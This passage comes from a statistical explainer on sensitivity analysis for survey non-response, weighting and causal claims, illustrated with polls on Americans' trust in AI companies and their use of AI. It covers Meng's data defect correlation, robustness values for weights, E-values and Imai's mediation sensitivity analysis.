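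Worst-case bounds assume nothing about non-respondents, but they are too wide to be useful here. They allow for the possibility that nearly all non-respondents trust AI companies just as much as the possibility that non-respondents and respondents hold the same opinions. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about non-respondents, and with a 3% response rate, that assumption determines almost the whole result. For example, an analyst who assumed that between 45% and 75% of non-respondents lack confidence would get a range of 45% to 75% for the whole population.

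### How different non-respondents would have to be

It is more informative to start from the conclusion and work backwards. Suppose the claim is that most US adults lack confidence in AI companies. The tipping point is the difference between respondents and non-respondents at which the true figure would be exactly 50%:

$$\text{tipping gap} = \frac{p - 0.5}{1-r} = \frac{0.59-0.50}{0.97} \approx 0.093$$

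The majority disappears if just under 50% of non-respondents lack confidence, about 9 points lower than the share among respondents. This calculation also ignores the weights, although an analyst can treat the gap as the difference that remains after weighting.

Nine points is large compared with the average error of 2.6 points in Pew's test of probability panels. Non-respondents would have to differ from respondents by about three-quarters of the 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question, even after Pew had weighted on party. However, the panels in the same test overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, so an error this large can happen when answers to a question are closely related to whether people take surveys.

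If people who dislike AI are less willing to respond, as in the German study, the true majority is larger than 59%. The majority could disappear only if people who dislike AI were more willing to respond, or if a large number of people had no opinion.

Undercounting people with no opinion is probably the more serious threat. If 21% of all adults had no opinion, instead of the 7% in Pew's survey, and the rest split as before, exactly half of all adults would lack confidence. Those who lack confidence would still outnumber those who have it by the same ratio, so a claim about that ratio is safer than a claim about a majority of all adults.

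Other claims based on the same survey have different tipping points. Among Republicans, 53% lack confidence, so a gap of only about 3 points would remove the majority. The claim that majorities in both parties lack confidence is therefore much more fragile than the claim that a national majority does.

A tipping point doesn't show whether the gap exists, so the analyst has to compare it with gaps on other questions, and people can reasonably disagree about which questions are similar enough. Still, once the tipping point is known, a sceptic who thinks the majority is an illusion has to explain why people who trust AI companies would avoid surveys to that extent.

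### A tiny correlation in a large population

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact expression for the error in a sample average. Each person in the population has two values, *R* and *Y*. *R* is 1 if the survey includes the person's answer and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is 1 if the person trusts AI companies and 0 otherwise. The population has *N* people, the sample has *n*, and the share sampled is *f* = *n*/*N*.

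The sample average is the average of *RY* across the population divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *Y* leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The error is therefore

$$\bar Y_{\text{sample}} - \bar Y_{\text{population}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,Y)}{f} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma$$

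Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *Y*, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a yes-or-no answer when the true share is *p*, and *ρ* is the data defect correlation, the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. In a simple random sample, *ρ* differs from zero only by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Any systematic link between taking part and trust moves it further from zero.

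The best-known use of this formula is in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues. They compared three surveys from early 2021 with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Because they knew the true figure, they could calculate *ρ* instead of guessing it.

| Survey | Typical size | How it found respondents | Error in May 2021 |
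|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Random selection from active Facebook users | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Random selection from households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | KnowledgePanel, a probability panel | 4 points too high |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals of the two large surveys were so narrow that they almost always missed it. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official count may have been slightly wrong, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error in May would have been at least 14 points.

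Random selection alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The Census Bureau selected households at random and weighted the results on education and race, yet its estimate was 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues also found that the errors of the large surveys grew from a few points in January to these levels in May, so the surveys exaggerated the growth in vaccination as well as its level.

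The formula gives a correlation of only about 0.01 for the Facebook survey in May. The correlation is so small because hardly anyone is in the sample, and this makes it easy to misjudge. Anthropic's survey, with 51,993 respondents from an opt-in panel, is a good example. If *N* is about 270 million, *p* is 15% and *ρ* is 0.002, the error is

$$0.002 \times \sqrt{\frac{270{,}000{,}000-51{,}993}{51{,}993}} \times \sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85} = 0.002 \times 72 \times 0.357 \approx 0.051$$

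or about 5 percentage points. A simple random sample with the same typical error would contain

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\rho^2 (N-n)} \approx 48$$

people. Allowing only for unequal weights, the effective sample size was about 26,700.

| Data defect correlation | Error in a 15% estimate | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.3 points | 770 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 points | 190 |
| 0.002 | 5.1 points | 48 |

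A correlation of 0.002 can reflect a substantial difference in who takes part. If 10% of people really trust AI companies and the survey reports 15%, then about one in 3,500 trusting people took part, compared with one in 5,500 of everyone else. Trusting people were therefore 1.6 times as likely to be in the sample, which is plausible for a panel whose members sign themselves up online. Republicans were also about 1.6 times as likely as Democrats to answer the 2021 survey of state legislators.

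The same test applies to Pew's 59% majority. If the true figure were 50%, people who lack confidence would have to be 1.44 times as likely as others to be among Pew's respondents (59/41). The correlation would be about 0.0008, less than half the 0.002 in Anthropic's example, even though the error would be 9 points instead of 5. The correlation depends on sample size, so it isn't comparable between surveys of different sizes. The ratio of participation rates is easier to interpret.

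The formula is exact, but calculating *ρ* requires a benchmark. Bradley and colleagues had one for vaccination, and no one has one for trust. A pollster could add a question with a known answer to a trust survey and calculate *ρ* for that question, but selection that is strong on one question can be absent on another. The version above applies to unweighted averages. Bradley and colleagues extend it to weighted averages, where *ρ* measures the defect that remains after weighting.

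### Errors in the weights

Hartman and Huang developed a method for weighted surveys. It compares each respondent's actual weight, *w*, with an ideal weight, *w*\*, which the pollster would have used if it could also have weighted on the missing variable. The difference is *ε* = *w* − *w*\*. Both sets of weights average 1, so *ε* averages zero. It is positive for people whose answers count too much.

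The published estimate is the average of *wY* in the sample. Apart from chance, the true figure is the average of *w*\**Y*. The bias is therefore the average of *εY*, which equals the covariance of *ε* and *Y* because *ε* averages zero:

$$\text{bias} = \text{Cov}(\varepsilon, Y) = \rho_{\varepsilon}\,\text{SD}(\varepsilon)\,\text{SD}(Y)$$

Nobody knows SD(*ε*), but it has a simple relationship to the actual weights. Among people who are alike on every variable the pollster used, the ideal weights should average out to the actual weight. For example, a group in which everyone has a weight of 1 might really need weights of 0.5 for its keen AI users and 1.5 for an equal number of non-users. The errors are then unrelated to the actual weights, so the variances add up:

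$$\text{var}(w^*) = \text{var}(w) + \text{var}(\varepsilon)$$

Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error, or var(*ε*)/var(*w*\*). Then var(*ε*) equals var(*w*) multiplied by $R^2/(1-R^2)$, and the bias is

$$\text{bias} = \rho_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\text{var}(Y)\,\text{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

The analyst can calculate var(*Y*) and var(*w*) from the survey but has to assume values for the other two quantities. $R^2$ measures how imbalanced the missing variable remains after weighting. The correlation $\rho_{\varepsilon}$ measures how closely the errors in the weights follow people's answers. If either is zero, there is no bias. For example, a panel could contain far too many cat owners without affecting its trust estimate if cat owners trust AI companies as much as everyone else does.

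The robustness value combines the two into one number. It is the smallest share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the answers that the error would have to explain to move the estimate to a chosen threshold *b*. Setting $R^2$ and $\rho_{\varepsilon}^2$ equal to each other and solving for them gives

$$RV = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{a^2+4a}-a\right), \qquad a = \frac{(\hat p - b)^2}{\text{var}(Y)\,\text{var}(w)}$$

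For Pew's 59%, the natural threshold is 50%. The variance of the answers is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.242. When weights average 1, their variance is the design effect minus 1, which is about 0.36 for this survey. So *a* is 0.0081/(0.242 × 0.36), or 0.093, and the robustness value is 0.26. Because Pew rounds its margin of error, the robustness value could be from 0.24 to 0.29.

The error in the weights would therefore have to explain 26% of the variation in the ideal weights and 26% of the variation in people's answers. Explaining 26% of the variation in answers requires a correlation of 0.51, which would be extraordinary for a single missing variable. But the two shares don't have to be equal. A weaker correlation is enough if the ideal weights differ more from the actual ones:

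| Correlation between weight errors and answers | Share of variation in ideal weights due to error | Design effect of the ideal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 4.7 |

Every row would reduce the 59% to 50%. The row for a correlation of 0.2 is more plausible than a reader might think from the robustness value alone, because a design effect of 2.2 is not much higher than the 2.0 of Pew's 2025 address survey. Anyone using this method should look at the whole range of combinations, not only the single number.

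The robustness value also rises as the published weights become more equal, because the method measures the error relative to those weights. If a KnowledgePanel survey with a design effect of 1.07 had found the same 59%, its robustness value would be 0.49, almost twice Pew's. A biased sample with nearly equal weights would score just as well, so the robustness value is a poor way to rank surveys.

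### Comparing a missing variable with known ones

Hartman and Huang judge whether a missing variable could be strong enough by comparing it with variables the pollster used. The analyst removes one of these, such as education, recalculates the weights, and measures how much they change and how closely the changes follow people's answers. This gives values of $R^2$ and $\rho_{\varepsilon}$ for a hypothetical missing variable as important as education, and the formula converts them into a bias.

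*Sensitivity analysis for survey weights*, a guide to software for the method, works through an artificial poll of 1,000 people. Support for a policy is 54% before weighting and 47% after. The robustness value for a threshold of 50% is only 0.05. A missing variable as strong as education would have an $R^2$ of 0.32 and a correlation of 0.06, and would shift the estimate by 2.5 points. The estimate is 3.2 points below the threshold, so a variable about 1.2 times as strong as education could turn the minority into a majority if including it raised the estimate.

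The guide's output lists a minimum relative strength of 18 for education, which means that a variable would have to be 18 times as strong as education to bring support down to zero (46.8/2.5). This figure is easy to misread as reassuring, but few people would be interested in that threshold. With the 50% threshold that the guide uses elsewhere, the minimum relative strength is 1.2.

None of the six variables in the artificial poll had a correlation stronger than 0.07. If the same were true of a variable missing from Pew's weights, removing the majority would require ideal weights with a design effect of about 8, which is hard to believe. But an artificial poll about an unnamed policy is weak evidence about trust in AI companies.

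Pew could run the same comparison on its own data, and party would be a good variable to start with. In a rough version based on published figures, five points too many Democrats and five too few Republicans would move Pew's estimate by 0.6 points, so an imbalance in a missing variable would have to move it 15 times as far to eliminate the majority. Comparisons like this are persuasive only if the missing variable resembles the known ones. Willingness to take surveys might be much more closely related to trust than party is, and data on party can't rule that out.

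### AI use as a missing weighting variable

AI use is the most obvious candidate for a missing variable, because it is probably related both to taking online surveys and to trusting AI companies. Pew weights on internet use, but that should correct only part of the difference in AI use between respondents and the public.

Pew asked the same respondents about chatbot use and about confidence in companies, so it can test how much hidden selection on chatbot use could change the trust estimate. The analyst assumes a true share of chatbot users, adds it to the raking targets, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this for a range of shares. This shows whether the estimate depends on the share of chatbot users, even if the true share is unknown.

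Suppose that 50% of chatbot users lack confidence in AI companies, compared with 68% of non-users. These figures are invented, but they fit Pew's published results, in which 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% lack confidence. If only 40% of adults used chatbots, the corrected share lacking confidence would be 61%. If 65% did, it would be 56%. The majority would disappear only if everyone used chatbots. AI use alone could overturn Pew's result only if the difference between users and non-users were very large or the panel's estimate of the number of users were badly wrong.

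For weighting on AI use to work, use and trust must be correlated, but the pollster doesn't need to know whether use raises trust or trust leads to use. The pollster does need a reliable benchmark for AI use, and that benchmark changes unusually fast. SSRS (2026) found that the share of Americans who had used an AI chatbot in the past week rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May.

PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that these surveys had 991 and 1,030 respondents and that the margin of error in May was 3.6 points. Chance can't explain a 13-point rise between samples of that size. But SSRS added Meta AI to its list of platforms in March, so someone who used only Meta AI would have counted as a non-user in February and as a user in May. This may account for some of the rise, but most of it is probably real, since weekly use of ChatGPT rose from 36% to 43% and of Google's Gemini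 from 25% to 38%.

Other probability panels show rapid growth in AI use. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

Weighting to an out-of-date benchmark could do more harm than leaving the variable out. In the invented example, users and non-users differ by 18 points. A pollster who weighted a May survey to February's level of AI use would set the share of users 13 points too low and overstate lack of confidence by 2.3 points (0.13 × 18). That error is larger than the margin of error in Pew's survey.

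Official statistics on AI use come out too slowly to solve the problem. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, the Census Bureau found that 57% of adults lived in a household where someone had used AI in the previous two months. The bureau collected those answers in June 2025 and published them in April 2026. The figure also describes households, so a pollster couldn't use it to weight individuals even if it were current.

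Estimates of AI use also depend on question wording. In February, 49% of adults told Pew that they ever used a chatbot, and 34% used one at least several times a week. SSRS put weekly use at 52% in the same month, which is higher than Pew's figure for any use. SSRS asked about a list of named platforms, which may have reminded people of products they don't think of as chatbots. In March, Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) put weekly use at 50%. Pew also asked how often people interact with AI of any kind, and 51% said about once a day or more. A pollster who asked one of these questions but weighted to the answers to another would introduce error into an estimate that might have been accurate without the weighting.

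The best available benchmark may be a frequent survey of a probability panel. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Ipsos began a monthly series on AI use. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that several questions differ from those in its earlier polls. For example, the top answer for days of use is now "5 or more days", so the new series can't extend Edelman's figure for six days or more. A pollster could copy the current wording and weight its own sample to the result from the same month.

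Even this benchmark would contain hidden selection if people who avoid AI also avoid joining panels. For a national figure such as Pew's 59%, it is probably better to publish estimates under several assumed levels of AI use than to choose one level and weight the sample to match it. Weighting is easier to justify for opt-in samples such as Prolific's, where AI use can differ much more from that of the population.

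### Letting people decline at random

All these checks rely on assumptions about people who didn't answer. Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, proposes changing the survey to collect some evidence about them. The pollster asks a randomly chosen group of respondents whether they want to answer questions on a subject, and gives the rest the questions without offering a choice. Because the choice is offered at random, it affects who answers but has no direct effect on what they think.

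Suppose a pollster gives 1,000 people the usual questions about AI companies, and 59% lack confidence. Another 1,000 people can choose between questions about AI and questions about sport. Of these, 600 choose AI, and 65% of them lack confidence. The two groups were alike before the choice, so about 59% of the second group should lack confidence overall. The figure for the 400 who chose sport must therefore be

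$$\frac{59\% - 0.6 \times 65\%}{0.4} = 50\%$$

If people who were keen to discuss AI were 15 points more likely to lack confidence than people who weren't, that would be direct evidence of the kind of selection that could make Pew's figure too high. If both groups lacked confidence at the same rate, this selection would be less of a concern. The test needs a large sample, because chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points between groups of 1,000 and 600 people.

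Bailey also suggests asking people how willing they are to discuss a subject, separately from their opinions on it. In two surveys that used these techniques, Bailey found signs of hidden selection. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' feelings about President Obama was 20 points wider on a "feeling thermometer" scale among people who were highly willing to respond. If opinions of AI companies follow the same pattern, surveys may exaggerate the 12-point difference between the parties.

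Bailey argues that weighting can make this kind of bias worse. Suppose a poll should include ten young working-class men but gets only five, and those five are unusually interested in politics. Doubling their weights gives more influence to people who don't represent the group. The same could happen with the few people on an online panel who never use AI.

Bailey uses a selection model to extend the experiment's results to the whole population. The model jointly estimates each person's chance of responding and their opinion, including the correlation between the parts of each that the recorded variables don't explain. Ordinary weighting is enough if that correlation is zero. Otherwise, the model corrects the estimate by assuming that the trend from willing to reluctant respondents continues among people who never responded.

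That projection is the weak point, because everyone in the experiment had at least opened the survey. The pattern may be a reasonable guide to a panel's inactive members, who once agreed to take part, but people who throw away every letter from a pollster may have little in common with people who open a survey and prefer questions about sport.

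## E-values and Imai's sensitivity analysis for causal claims

The methods in this section test causal claims based on survey data, such as the claim that using AI makes people less afraid of it. They do not show that a sample represents the public, so a poll can pass all of them and still report the wrong percentage of people who use or fear AI.

In Anthropic's survey, for example, 70% of people who don't use AI at all were worried that it will displace jobs, compared with 54% of people who use it at work every day. Anthropic suggests that experience may help people develop skills that make job loss seem less of a threat, or may show them what AI can't do. Both explanations assume that using AI reduces fear but, as with trust, the people who took up AI may have differed from the start.

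### How an E-value works

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to show how easily a confounder could produce such a gap. It is the weakest link that an unmeasured confounder could have with both the supposed cause and the outcome and still account for the whole association. They express the strength of each link as a risk ratio, which is one group's percentage divided by another's. For Anthropic's figures, the risk ratio is 70/54, or about 1.30, and the E-value is

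$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.30 + \sqrt{1.30 \times 0.30} \approx 1.92$$

A confounder could therefore explain the whole gap if it were 1.92 times as common among non-users as among daily users and also made people 1.92 times as likely to worry. If either link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. Imagine that AI use has no effect on worry, but that some trait makes people *d* times as likely to worry and is *g* times as common among non-users as among daily users. If a share *p* of non-users have the trait, the risk ratio in the survey will be

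$$\frac{1+(d-1)p}{1+(d-1)p/g}$$

This ratio grows with *p*. It is highest when every non-user has the trait, and then it equals the bounding factor:

$$B = \frac{d\,g}{d+g-1}$$

The limit also holds for more complicated confounders, including several acting together. Setting *d* equal to *g* and solving *B* = *RR* gives the E-value.

In the worst case for Anthropic's figures, all non-users and 52% of daily users have the trait. About 70% of people with the trait worry about job loss, compared with 37% of people without it. These rates would produce the survey's figures of 70% worry among non-users and 54% among daily users, even if AI use had no effect on worry.

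An E-value of 1.92 is low compared with those in well-known medical cases. An example on CRAN, the main archive of software for the statistical language R, uses an early study in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, which gives an E-value of 20.95. VanderWeele and Ding also discuss a study in which breastfed children had 0.80 times the leukaemia risk of others. Analysts invert ratios below 1 before calculating the E-value, which in this case is 1.8. They considered the evidence that breastfeeding prevents leukaemia much weaker than the evidence that it prevents deaths from respiratory infection, where the E-value was above 7.

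### The confidence limit

VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value, for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of either group, so this calculation relies on assumptions. At least 2,717 respondents used AI daily at work, because that many used it daily both at work and at home. Suppose there were exactly 2,717 daily work users and 10,000 non-users. Dividing both by the whole survey's design effect of about 1.95 gives effective sizes of about 1,390 and 5,130. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is then

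$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.70}{5130 \times 0.70}+\frac{1-0.54}{1390 \times 0.54}} \approx 0.026$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.23 to 1.37, and the E-value for its lower end is 1.76. Halving the assumed number of non-users would hardly change either result. Chance is a minor problem in a survey this large, so the claim depends almost entirely on whether a strong enough confounder exists.

### Which confounders could be strong enough

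Some candidate confounders are too weak to explain the whole gap. The bounding factor is always smaller than either of the two links, so each link has to exceed 1.30. Worry about job loss was 67% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans, a ratio of 1.08. Even if every non-user were a Democrat and every daily user a Republican, party could explain only a small part of the gap. The ratio is 1.12 between households without children and households with them, and only 1.25 between Iowa, the most worried state, and Mississippi, the least worried.

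Education probably works in the opposite direction. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than people with a high school education or less, and the heaviest AI users were disproportionately college-educated. If daily work users are also disproportionately college-educated, comparing people with equal education would widen the gap.

Enthusiasm for new technology is a more serious candidate confounder. Nearly two-thirds of people who use AI daily both at work and at home call themselves early adopters or experimenters, compared with 30% of the public. If 35% of daily work users and 80% of non-users were not early adopters, non-users would be 2.3 times as likely not to be early adopters, a ratio above the E-value.

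However, the trait would also have to be strongly linked to worry. The groups differ by 45 points on the trait, so to explain a 16-point gap, worry would have to differ by about 36 points (16/0.45) between people with and without it. For example, 77% of people who aren't early adopters would have to worry about job loss, compared with 42% of early adopters. Anthropic reported no difference nearly that large between demographic groups. A more ordinary difference of 15 points would explain about 7 of the 16 points. Anthropic asked its respondents about both early adoption and job loss, so it could replace these guesses with real figures.

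Employment could matter too. Everyone who uses AI at work has a job, while the non-users include retired people, who may worry about their children's jobs or may not worry about jobs at all.

Less confounding is needed to shrink the gap than to remove it. If the true figures were 70% and 62%, the risk ratio would be 1.13. To find the confounding that could turn 1.13 into 1.30, the analyst applies the E-value formula to 1.30 divided by 1.13, which gives 1.56. Enthusiasm for technology, perhaps combined with differences in age and occupation, could plausibly reach that level. E-values do not address the possibility that fear of job loss makes people avoid AI. Anthropic's figures are therefore compatible with a real effect of using AI, but they are weak evidence for one.

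### Extending the method to selection

VanderWeele and Ding point out that the E-value doesn't account for selection bias. Such bias could create the link between AI use and worry if anxious non-users and relaxed daily users were especially likely to take surveys.

Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derive a limit for this kind of bias. It multiplies two bounding factors, one for each group:

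$$B_S = \frac{d_1 s_1}{d_1+s_1-1} \times \frac{d_0 s_0}{d_0+s_0-1}$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_0$ measure how strongly some hidden trait, such as general anxiety, is linked to worry about job loss among non-users and daily users, respectively. For non-users, $s_1$ measures how much more common the trait is inside the survey than outside it. For daily users, $s_0$ measures how much more common the trait is outside the survey than inside it. The limit assumes that people with the same AI use and the same hidden trait worry equally, whether or not they took part.

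If all four numbers are equal, the smallest value that could explain the whole association is

$$\sqrt{RR}+\sqrt{RR-\sqrt{RR}} = 1.14+\sqrt{1.30-1.14} \approx 1.54$$

This threshold is lower than 1.92, but it requires four links instead of two, and selection must work in opposite directions, with too many anxious non-users and too few anxious daily users in the survey. If the survey contains too many anxious people in both groups, part of the bias cancels. Smith and VanderWeele show that when selection is associated with higher risk in both groups, only two links matter and the threshold is the ordinary E-value, 1.92.

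Smith and VanderWeele use the example of a Brazilian study of Zika virus and microcephaly, a birth defect. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Its odds ratio was 73.1, so all four links would have to reach 16.6 for selection bias alone to explain the result, or 6.7 to explain the lower confidence limit. They judged this very unlikely. A threshold of 1.54 is too low to dismiss selection bias in the same way, especially for an opt-in panel.

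*Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to cover confounding, selection and wrongly recorded answers together in a single calculation. For Anthropic's figures, multiplying the bounding factor for confounding by the two for selection shows that six links of 1.40 each could explain the entire observed association.

### Objections to the E-value

Ioannidis and colleagues object that the E-value adds no information to the risk ratio, because anyone can calculate one from the other. They also worry that researchers will report it instead of thinking about actual confounders. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed papers published by the end of 2018 that calculated E-values for original data, and compared them with other papers from the same journal issues. Few of the papers with E-values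 concluded that confounding threatened their results.

VanderWeele has defended the E-value as an extension of a famous argument about smoking. Felton's *Ding and VanderWeele, “Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions”* (2017) recounts that sceptics suggested an unknown biological trait caused people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues replied that the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and sixty times as common among two-pack-a-day smokers. The reply also used only the observed association, but it showed how extraordinary the trait would have to be.

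The defence is convincing for smoking because nobody could name a trait strong enough to explain away the association. An E-value of 1.92 is much weaker evidence against confounding, so the conclusion depends mostly on which plausible confounders can be named.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022) answer the question in their title, *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, with the subtitle "Both and neither!" The E-value can be too pessimistic because the bounding factor describes the worst case, in which every non-user has the trait. If only 40% of non-users had it, two links of 1.92 would produce a risk ratio of 1.15, not 1.30. The E-value can also encourage optimism, because a reader who considers confounders one at a time may dismiss each as too weak, although several weak ones together could be strong enough.

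The E-value also depends on which answer the analyst counts. In the same data, 46% of daily users and 30% of non-users were *not* worried, which gives a risk ratio of 1.53 and an E-value of 2.44. Comparing E-values between surveys is therefore risky, particularly when the outcomes are common.

VanderWeele and Ding anticipated some of these problems. They propose no threshold for a good E-value, and they stress that its meaning depends on which confounders the study has already adjusted for. Anthropic's two percentages are weighted but not otherwise adjusted for confounders. An E-value of 1.92 would be more impressive if it came from comparing people of the same age, occupation and education. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) again propose that researchers routinely report E-values for causal claims. That seems reasonable if the researchers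 also name the most likely confounders and estimate their strength.

### Why a message changes trust

A randomized experiment prevents confounding between a cause and its outcome, but it doesn't show why the cause works. Suppose a researcher gives a random half of 2,000 respondents a developer's safety commitment to read, such as a promise to let outside experts test each new model. The other half read about the company's offices. Everyone then rates the company's honesty from 1 to 7 and their trust in it from 0 to 10. Average trust is 0.6 points higher among people who read the commitment, and the researcher thinks this is because the commitment made the company seem more honest.

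Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give this idea an exact meaning. Let *t* be 1 if a person reads the commitment and 0 otherwise. $M_i(t)$ is the honesty rating that person *i* would then give, and $Y_i(t,m)$ is their trust if they read text *t* and gave honesty rating *m*. The mediated effect is

$$\delta_i(t) = Y_i\big(t, M_i(1)\big) - Y_i\big(t, M_i(0)\big)$$

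For someone who would rate the company's honesty at 5 after reading the commitment and at 4 otherwise, the mediated effect is the change in trust if the text stayed the same and only the honesty rating moved from 4 to 5. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can read the commitment and also hold the opinion they would have held without reading it. The rest of the total effect is the direct effect, which might arise, for example, because the commitment also makes the company seem more competent.

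To estimate the average mediated effect from the experiment, the researcher needs an assumption called sequential ignorability. It has two parts, in which $T_i$ is the text the person received, $X_i$ stands for traits recorded beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of":

$$\{Y_i(t',m),\,M_i(t)\} \perp T_i \mid X_i \qquad\qquad Y_i(t',m) \perp M_i(t) \mid T_i=t,\,X_i$$

The left condition requires that the text people receive is unrelated to how they would respond to it, which random assignment guarantees. The right condition requires that the honesty rating is as good as random among people with the same text and the same recorded traits.

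Randomising the message doesn't randomise respondents' opinions of the company's honesty. Someone who has always liked technology companies will probably rate the company highly on both honesty and trust, whichever message they read. The link between honesty and trust would then partly reflect this earlier attitude, and recruiting more respondents wouldn't fix the problem.

### How the estimate changes with rho

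The usual analysis fits two regressions:

$$M_i = \alpha_2+\beta_2T_i+\varepsilon_{i2} \qquad\qquad Y_i = \alpha_3+\beta_3T_i+\gamma M_i+\varepsilon_{i3}$$

Under sequential ignorability, the average mediated effect is $\beta_2\gamma$. In the invented experiment, the commitment raises perceived honesty by 0.5 points, and each additional point of perceived honesty is associated with 0.8 more points of trust. The mediated effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so perceived honesty seems to mediate two-thirds of the total effect of 0.6.

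The mediation sensitivity parameter, rho (ρ), is the correlation between the two error terms, $\varepsilon_{i2}$ and $\varepsilon_{i3}$. It is unrelated to the data defect correlation, which has the same symbol. Sequential ignorability implies that rho is zero. If an attitude that the researcher didn't record raises both honesty ratings and trust, rho is positive. Imai and colleagues show that the mediated effect for any given rho is

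$$\bar\delta = \frac{\beta_2\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left(\tilde\rho-\rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of trust and perceived honesty among people who read the same text, and $\tilde\rho$ is the correlation between the two ratings among those people. In the example, these are 2.4, 1.5 and 0.5.

| Assumed rho | Effect through perceived honesty | Direct effect |
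|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.72 |

The total effect is 0.6 in every row because, under random assignment, its estimate doesn't depend on $\rho$. The mediated effect reaches zero at $\rho = 0.5$. This zero point always equals $\tilde\rho$, so a researcher can find it by correlating honesty and trust among people who read the same text.

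Any value of rho between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well, so the researcher has to judge which values are plausible. That judgement is easier because rho squared equals the share of the unexplained variation in honesty due to a confounder, multiplied by the corresponding share for trust. For example, rho would be 0.5 if a confounder explained half of the unexplained variation in each (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). If people's general attitude to technology companies explained 36% of each, rho would be 0.36 and the mediated effect would fall to 0.13. This is a realistic threat because that attitude is close to what both questions measure. Recording the attitude before anyone reads the text, and adding it to both regressions, would remove much of the problem.

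Imai and colleagues apply the method to a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The public order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by an estimated 0.51 points on a seven-point scale by making students more concerned about public order. This mediated effect would be zero at a rho of −0.68, but its confidence interval would already include zero at about −0.49, so a researcher should report both values.

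The sign of rho also matters. Conservative students might care more about public order and also sympathize more with the Klan, which would make rho positive and the true mediated effect larger than the estimate. In the trust experiment, the most likely confounder also makes rho positive, but there the estimate is too high.

The method covers only confounders that existed before the experiment. If the commitment reminded people that AI is dangerous, this could change both their honesty ratings and their trust, and the rho analysis wouldn't account for it. The analysis also assumes that perceived honesty affects trust. Some people may first decide whether they trust the company and then rate its honesty to match.

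### When errors depend on the outcome

Imai and colleagues left errors in measuring the intermediate variable to later research. Another 2010 paper, by Imai and Yamamoto, covers errors in measuring the *cause* that depend on the outcome. Purely random errors usually make an effect look smaller, but these can make it look larger. Imai and Yamamoto derive bounds on the effect under different assumptions about these errors.

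A survey that asks people whether they have read a safety commitment could easily have this problem. Suppose 120 of the 300 respondents who trust the company say they have read it, and so do 140 of the 700 who don't. Trust is then 46% among people who say they have read it and 24% among everyone else, a difference of 22 points. But people who trust the company may be more likely to mistakenly believe they have read it.

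If 60 of the 120 trusting self-reported readers were wrong, the survey would actually contain 200 readers, 60 of whom trust the company, and 800 non-readers, 240 of whom do. Both shares are 30%, so the difference would disappear. A researcher who was sure that no more than 30 of them had misremembered, and that nobody else had, could put the true difference between 12 and 22 points. That range would describe an effect of reading only if readers and non-readers were otherwise alike. An experiment avoids the problem of misremembering because the researcher knows who saw which text.

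### Omitted variables in a weighted regression

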